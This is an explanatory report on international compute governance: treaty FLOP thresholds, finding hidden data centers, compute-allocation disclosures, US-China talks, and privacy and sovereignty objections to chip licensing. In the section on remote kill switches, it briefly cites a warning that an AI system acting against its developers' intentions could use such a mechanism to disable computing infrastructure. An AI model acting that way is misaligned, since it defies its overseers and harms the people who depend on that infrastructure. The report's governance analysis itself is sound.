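For monitored chips, inspectors can use the workload checks described earlier. If those fail, they can have the power cut to the whole building. As a last resort, governments could halt production of new chips, because so few factories make them. None of these measures work on hidden chips, since inspectors can't check or shut down a data center they haven't found. However, if no new chips escape monitoring, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

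### Where the proposals draw the line

The strictest proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to prevent anyone, possibly for decades, from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

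Two proposals would allow runs a thousand times larger. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes ruling out superintelligence and AI that could fully replace human workers, while leaving room for AI that people use as a tool. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) has the same upper limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips with chip tracking and export controls.

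| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Regulates training above | Limits on hardware speed or quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (as an example) | None given | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (as an example) |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

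Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as a prohibition, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as a typical figure above which a government might look more closely. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is tighter than its limit on total compute, since a cluster with a peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% utilization.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would make it illegal to repeat the training of almost any well-known recent model. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute and DeepSeek-R1 about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, but developers could barely improve them, because Article IV of the draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training done after pretraining. If these later stages take 10% of a model's training compute, the low end of the industry estimates cited earlier, those stages alone would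 use 20 times the limit for a model on GPT-4's scale.

A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would still allow new models like DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. A limit of 10²⁷ would allow every model with a public compute estimate, since the largest, Grok 4, took about half that much. Aguirre chose 10²⁷ because it was higher than any model had reached. If the compute used for the largest model kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, it passed 10²⁷ around the end of that year.

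MIRI chose a low number mainly because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also cites the strong abilities of current models and the algorithmic progress that will occur before any treaty takes effect. *Taking control* (2023) had already recommended 10²⁴ FLOP as a global cap, when that was "around the size of ChatGPT". Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty around the same idea in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

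A low line is safer if dangerous abilities need little compute, but it is much harder to enforce. Suppose a cheater is willing to train in secret for about ten months, using H100s at 40% utilization:

| Line | H100s needed | Power | Data centers worldwide with at least that much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 MW | Roughly 1,300–30,000 |
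| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | 100 MW | Well below the 335–1,325 that exceed 10 MW |

The counts come from a 2023 estimate that is probably too low and leaves out buildings that nobody has labeled a data center, such as a warehouse with a few racks of chips. Inspectors would have to watch at most several hundred large sites to enforce a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, but they would have to rule out tens of thousands of small ones to enforce a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

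Scher and colleagues would ban groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about 18 days.

### Finding hidden data centers

Satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but often miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

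Electricity records can help, but a steady 10-megawatt load may also belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. The method also requires the local utility's cooperation, and a cheater can avoid it by generating power on site. Vibration sensors can reveal an underground facility, but only if someone already suspects the location and can put the sensors nearby.

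Sales records cover more chips than satellites do, but they leave 4.5 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count without a named owner. Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million of these to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI has located far fewer chips than it has matched to owners. It has identified the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for the largest sites.

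Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If those chips were as fast as H100s and all in one place, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. A secret cluster of that size is very unlikely, because it would need about a gigawatt of power. A hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each are more plausible, and each could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

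The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no measures for finding hidden sites, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Scher and colleagues would search for such sites using satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers, spies and short-notice inspections. They also insist on finding old chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them.

### The enforcement breaking point

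Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. For satellite detection, this threshold is near the amount of training that 10,000 H100s can do in ten months, or about 10²⁶ FLOP.

Better algorithms make a treaty harder to enforce because they reduce the number of chips a cheater needs. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which 10,000 H100s can supply in ten months. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a cheater will need only 1,000 chips in about two years and 100 in about four. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, the same reductions would take one year and two years. The treaty's limit would have to fall at the same pace to keep covering the capability, and inspectors would soon have to look for sites too small to detect.

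More efficient chips make hidden sites smaller too, but only if the cheater can get new chips. An agreement that tracks all new production would leave cheaters with aging hardware. A falling threshold is also less of a problem for the other two tasks, which are monitoring known chips and finding hidden chip factories. Inspectors monitor each known chip individually, no matter how few chips a violation takes. A country might eventually hide a simple chip factory, but the factory would still be easier to find than the small data centers it supplied.

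Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the threshold. The experts would lower it when a new model matched the best earlier models on a broad set of tests using less compute. This would keep the threshold up to date but would not make small sites easier to find.

Scher and colleagues would try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research on more capable general AI. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that better algorithms would otherwise keep raising capability until ordinary home computers became dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of normal progress, and a similar advance could make an agreement unworkable with little warning.

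They think the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done banned research. These checks seem much weaker than counting chips, because a researcher can have an idea without leaving any trace.

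The research ban also assumes that humans do the research. Scher and colleagues concede that once an AI system can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. By the summer of 2026, many people at the leading companies thought such systems were close.

### From halting to pacing

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

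Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter and an early count of its signers, who included about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger and objected to phrases such as "may need the option to buy time". Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft, but thought that was why so many influential people had signed.

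The idea also has support outside the companies. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

The think tank IFP pointed out in August that "pacing" can mean many things. It found good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress. At the time, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. IFP therefore proposed conditional pacing. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky, and companies that crossed those thresholds would have incentives to move compute to serving customers or safety work.

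The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, had published a far more ambitious plan earlier in July. In its AI 2040 scenario, the United States and China jointly regulate AI under "Plan A". According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the scenario, the two countries track 98.5% of chips through audited sites. AI advances quickly in the early 2030s, then development pauses in the middle of the decade, at about the level of a human genius, while researchers work on making AI safe. The plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and assumes that untrackable compute won't become a serious problem for ten years.

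Even if 98.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were tracked, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If one developer controlled them all, it could match Grok 4's estimated training compute in seven weeks. The plan therefore depends on the untracked chips being spread among many owners.

A government could also start with its own companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest several rules for doing so:

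- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to stop improving their models, for example by spending all their compute on serving customers.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** A company might have to spend 70% on customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes. That would leave 5% for everything else.
- **A delay on internal use.** Companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
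- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government would set a maximum.

Lifland and colleagues consider the limit on risk the best option in principle but the hardest to carry out. Their example of a limit is less than 1% existential risk per month, which could still add up to about 11% over a year.

### Compute disclosures

In November, members of the AI Futures Project proposed a tool that most of these rules would need. Under verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), AI companies would regularly report what they use their compute for, and independent auditors would check the reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the process in three steps:

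1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, on which type of chip and for how many chip-hours.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. AI systems do part of the sorting and people do the rest.
3. It publishes the share of compute that went to each use.

A government or a group of companies could then cap the share that goes to capabilities R&D, meaning research and training that make models more capable. Larsen and Dean give an example of a company before and after such a change (the shares are rounded):

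| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capping research compute addresses what Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a "software overhang". If large training runs were only postponed, researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the delay, and the next permitted run would produce a sudden jump in capability. Others could also steal the unused algorithms in the meantime.

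Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. (An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems quickly build much better ones.) They don't think a year would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and want governments to use the time to set up something more lasting, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

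A simple calculation makes a delay of roughly this size believable. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 4.3. If a company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, its capabilities compute returns to the original level in about 19 months. Research would continue with less compute during those months, so the actual delay should be shorter.

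There are still good reasons to doubt the estimate. Larsen and Dean published quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail". January was only six weeks away, and no company had a tested system for disclosing its compute this way. The effect also depends on how much AI progress relies on compute for experiments, and researchers with fewer chips might choose their experiments more carefully.

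The definition of capabilities research is another weak point. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that many cases are borderline. A company that disguised just 5% of its total compute as safety work would raise its capabilities research from 15% to 20% of the total, a third more than the rules allow.

Auditors would also have to make sure they had seen all of a company's chips. Lifland argues that almost any rule on AI development has this problem, because a company can always do what is forbidden on unmonitored compute. Even a rule about safeguards requires auditors to account for all the chips, since a company might switch the safeguards off on some of them. This is a strong argument for starting with disclosures, which would be useful under many different policies. But the reliability of disclosures, like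 that of a treaty, would depend on how well auditors could find hidden compute.

### Distrust and the incentive to cheat

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause. If China joined the pause, developers elsewhere might catch up within a couple of years, so an agreement would eventually have to cover the whole world.

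Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and less valuable algorithms to steal. This is probably right for developers that follow closely behind the leaders. The argument becomes less convincing the longer the slowdown lasts, because Chinese companies can also do their own research.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an agreement can work without trust, but needs shared warning signs and brakes that both sides can enforce, so that each is confident enough that the other is also restrained. Verification is supposed to provide that confidence, but Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that both governments would still have to trust the initial chip count, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors,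 and believe that the other side wasn't using inspections to spy. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is already a contested basis for verification because some countries restrict exports of the hardware.

Friedman's main objection is that verification can't create a bargain that both sides want. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment. According to Friedman, Plan A gives itself only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. It also estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

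In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree that China won't accept permanent second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both countries. Such a threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it could also provoke retaliation like China's 2025 limits on rare earths.

A government that signed an agreement would still have a reason to cheat. Cheating is worthwhile unless the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is greater than the gain. The penalty therefore has to be more than 1.25 times the gain if inspectors would catch 80% of violations, and more than five times the gain if they would catch only 20%. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might not be deterred by any penalty.

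Scher and colleagues answer that leaders who understood the danger wouldn't see superintelligence as a prize, since it would threaten the country that built it as much as everyone else. If leaders come to share MIRI's view of the risk, they lose most of their incentive to cheat. The central disagreement is whether they will come to share it. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might understand the argument and still prefer an AI industry they control themselves.

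Even a government that wants to comply may struggle to enforce the rules at home. *Local detours on a narrow path* criticizes *A Narrow Path* for relying on national regulators to be independent enough from politics, and uses examples from Chinese technology, finance and energy policy to show how enforcement can fail. Friedman sees obstacles in the United States too, because a president can't simply reorganize privately owned data centers and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

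There is also no agreed response to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis doesn't cover what happens after inspectors detect one. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then allow countries to disrupt a dangerous project by other means. They don't specify which violations would justify which responses.

Governments might have to decide quickly how to respond if a country broke an agreement. If it expelled the inspectors from a data center the size of Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days and 10²⁷ in about four weeks. Sanctions take longer than that to work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries a decade or more to react, but it would also end the permitted uses of AI that they want to keep.

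Friedman describes a different deterrent in Plan A. China would put data centers in Canada and the United States would put some in Mongolia, so that each country could destroy the other's if the agreement broke down. Friedman objects that this could encourage a government to strike first during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack, while these data centers would be deliberately easy to destroy.

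Friedman would start with narrower measures, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers, and limited inspections of declared civilian data centers. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. People who disagree about the final goal could therefore support many of the same early steps.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

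Worry about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

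The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that this agreement did not appear in any written statement.

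None of these reported commitments limits training compute or lets either country inspect the other's data centers, but the dialogue could still help prepare for an agreement that does. IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid increases in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

Researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere have begun similar work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that each side can check through oversight, technical proofs or monitoring of infrastructure, and how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. The methods vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues say that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities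 and industry.

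## Privacy, concentrated power and sovereignty

Some objections to compute governance would remain even if every mechanism worked. The more reliably a government can monitor chips or cut off their owners' access, the more damage it can do by misusing that ability. Sastry and colleagues, who made the main argument for governing compute, describe many of these dangers themselves.

### What monitoring exposes

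People now use computers for almost everything, including their health, finances and politics, so a government that monitors computation could learn a lot about their private lives. Sastry and colleagues cite two critics who raise this concern, the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard.

Companies worry more about trade secrets. An AI developer may let only a few employees know how much compute went into a model, because a competitor could use the figure to estimate the cost of matching it. Cloud companies say little about where their data centers are and how they work, partly for security. Every report to a regulator adds another place where such details can leak. Sastry and colleagues warn that leaks could help dangerous capabilities spread, which the rules are meant to prevent.

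They reply that regulation should cover only industrial-scale compute and collect as little information as possible. A check on customers who rent enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would affect only large companies, and cloud providers could do it with their billing data. Future hardware might let a regulator check whether a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else about it. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent in "information barriers", which let inspectors confirm that a warhead fits an agreement without learning how the warhead works.

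This is a good answer for individuals as long as thresholds stay high. But MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring at 10²² FLOP, and renting H100s for a run of that size costs roughly $10,000 to $20,000, which many university labs could afford. If better algorithms force governments to lower their thresholds, more small users will lose their exemption.

The answer to privacy concerns is weaker for companies. Ansari writes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are "fundamentally in tension", because every method that hides more from the inspector also makes verification less certain. Even a cloud company's billing data can show a regulator that a customer is preparing a very large training run, which the customer's competitors would like to know.

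### Who controls the licenses

Only a few companies make advanced chips, but control over computing is still fairly widely distributed. A licensing office would concentrate it. Officials could approve allies quickly and keep critics waiting, or shut down a rival's chips by not renewing the licenses. Large AI companies could lobby for rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Ansari adds that the same powers could suppress academic and open-source research. The advocacy group ARI says the Trump administration applies vague criteria to model releases. A licensing office with criteria that vague could stop a company from computing at all.

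One proposed remedy is to require approval from several parties. How well this works depends on whether the parties must agree to grant a license or to refuse one. Suppose there are five approvers, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to an applicant. If all five must sign, the applicant has a 23% chance of being wrongly refused. If refusal takes three objections, that chance falls to about 0.1%, but a dangerous applicant then needs to persuade only three approvers instead of five.

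Sastry and colleagues see the same problem in their proposal for a shared start switch, which could give "enormous power" to everyone with a veto. They note that vetoes meant to protect people have sometimes blocked progress toward the goals they were supposed to serve. Majority voting avoids this but doesn't protect against a majority with a common interest, such as a group of allied governments.

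Legal limits are another remedy. A statute could specify which controls a regulator may use, what information it may demand, and whom it may regulate. Courts could review its decisions, and an internal watchdog could investigate complaints. These protections are valuable where courts are independent but would do little in an authoritarian state, where the risk of abuse is greatest.

Public compute programs address a narrower problem, the advantage of large companies. A university with access to government-funded chips depends less on Google or Microsoft. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also argues that people who can't get compute legally may turn to smugglers or unsupervised providers, and that subsidized access to a monitored cloud would keep more of them where auditors can see what they do. But public compute doesn't restrain a licensing office, and it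 gives the government another benefit that it can withhold from critics.

### A remote control as a target

If a regulator can switch off a chip remotely, so can anyone who steals the regulator's credentials or finds a flaw in the system. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' intentions, could use such a mechanism to disable computing infrastructure.

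This became a diplomatic issue on July 31, 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks", or hidden ways into a system, in its H20 chip. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. According to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also mentioned calls in Congress for tracking features on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

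A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains, but this one put the renewed sales at risk. Pan Helin, an expert adviser to China's industry ministry, defended the summons in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) as consistent with international practice.

Days later, Nvidia published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies its author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. The statement argues that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because one flaw could disable many systems at once. Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

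His historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted people's communications but kept a way for the government to read them. Researchers found flaws that would let others tamper with the system, and the government's access made people trust it less.

Nvidia had commercial reasons to say all this, since it wanted to keep selling to China and to discourage Congress from requiring new features. Some of Reber's examples, such as CT scanners, casino machines and game consoles, are beside the point because most proposals cover only AI chips in data centers. But he is right about the danger of a remote kill switch, and supporters of compute governance make the same argument.

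Supporters of hardware mechanisms reply that the most practical proposals don't need a backdoor. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) agrees that the Clipper chip was badly designed, but contrasts it with the Secure Enclave in Apple's iPhones, which lets only legitimate system software run and helps deter theft. A location check reveals nothing about what a chip is computing, and offline licensing doesn't need a connection to the chip. Someone who broke into the location server couldn't use it to take control of the chips.

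This reply deals with hackers better than with the government that issues the licenses. That government can stop a chip without remote access by not renewing its license. An attack that kept the licensing office offline for long enough would have the same effect on every chip whose license ran out. CNAS also argues that licensing would help fix new security flaws, because owners would have to keep updating their chips. An owner in China might consider those updates the real backdoor, because whoever signs the firmware can change what the chip does.

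Nvidia's position has shifted since Reber's statement, which distinguished hardware controls from optional software that the customer controls. Nvidia now plans to make its location software mandatory for some overseas cloud companies, though the software isn't a kill switch.

### Rules made in another country

A country without its own chip industry has to accept conditions set by countries that have one. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found that the big cloud companies offered AI chips in only 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. The researchers call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to inference the "Compute South", and those with neither the "Compute Desert".

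Gomes argues that restrictions deepen this dependence unless countries get a supervised alternative. Cheaper AI doesn't solve the problem, because a country that uses a foreign company's model still can't train one for its own language and laws, and it has to send its data abroad. For many poorer countries, downloading an open-weight model is the most realistic way to have AI they control. Gomes isn't against hardware controls, however, and wants chips to report on their use within a multilateral system like the one for nuclear inspections.

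The American rule of November 2026 is an example of this dependence. BIS justifies its license requirement for five countries, including Brazil, by citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes the rule for not explaining why Brazil is included and suggests that the reason may be a project under construction at the port of Pecém.

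Singapore's government replied that it does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and said it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said two days after the announcement that operators should comply. The government planned to notify all 117 approved data center projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

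On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept another American condition, which allows chips that American companies make in Malaysia to be exported only to the United States. He refused to extend the condition to companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its chip and electronics industries.

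Supporters of the controls can reply that a country may set conditions on its own technology, and that buyers are free to go elsewhere. But they have few alternatives, since American companies design most of the best AI chips and China doesn't yet make enough to export many.

A better reply is that more reliable checks could make the rules less sweeping. CNAS argues that the United States applies broad controls partly because it can't see where chips go after export. If Malaysian data centers could prove that they still had their chips, BIS would have less reason to treat the whole country as a risk. Malaysia could use the information too. Johari said his officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked proper records of who had bought chips, and Malaysia has asked Washington for the importers' names, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing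 advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). A chip registry open to both governments would help fill the gap in those records, though Washington would still decide who gets a license.

### Five guardrails, tested on chip licensing

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails against the dangers they describe. To see how much these would help, suppose a government required a renewable license for every new data-center AI chip, whether it was sold at home or abroad.

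| Guardrail | What it would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI chips | Small users get permanent licenses | Smugglers could split up their orders |
| Use methods that protect privacy | Chips accept licenses without reporting their work | Applications reveal who owns the chips |
| Control compute only where harm must be prevented in advance | Licenses serve only to prevent catastrophes and threats to national security | A license can't tell a dangerous training run from a harmless chatbot |
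| Review the rules at least once a year | Older chips could be exempted as they become less important | The lock stays in the hardware |
| Add legal limits and procedures | Owners can appeal | Foreign owners have less protection |

The first guardrail is hard to apply because each license covers a single chip, while the danger comes from many chips used together. If the government exempted anyone with 16 chips or fewer, a smuggler with 1,024 shell companies could buy 16,384 chips, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. CNAS says a shell company typically costs a few thousand dollars to set up online. At $3,000 each, the shell companies would cost about $3 million, less than 1% of the price of the chips. Without an exemption, a university with eight chips would need the government's permission to keep using them.

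Governments usually deal with harm by imposing a fine or tax afterward. Under the third guardrail, Sastry and colleagues would therefore use compute controls only for harms too large for anyone to pay for, such as a catastrophe. But a licensing system would also cover all the chips that serve chatbots or choose advertisements, so its supporters would have to show that the danger justifies burdening everyone else.

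Annual reviews would help keep the rules from becoming outdated, but they couldn't remove a lock that chipmakers had built into their chips. If a legislature repealed the law, someone would still have to issue permanent licenses for the existing chips. A later government could bring the system back quickly, since new chips might still have the lock.

It is difficult to decide whether chips should keep running while a court considers an appeal. Stopping them would deprive an honest owner of 16,384 H100s of computing time worth about $0.6 million to $1.2 million a day, at the rental prices used earlier. But if they keep running, a dishonest owner could repeat the Llama training run during a ten-week appeal.

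The guardrails offer the least protection to countries that import chips. Sastry and colleagues describe most of the procedures, such as public consultation and review by courts, as domestic safeguards. A Malaysian company might be able to appeal to an American court, but Malaysia's government would have no vote on the law. Giving other governments a share in approving licenses would address this more directly. Ansari found that nobody had implemented a detailed design for such an arrangement, and Aarne and Petrie's proposal for FlexHEG would give the decisive votes to major states or groups of states. Malaysia or Brazil might gain some influence by joining a group, but larger powers would still make most of the decisions.
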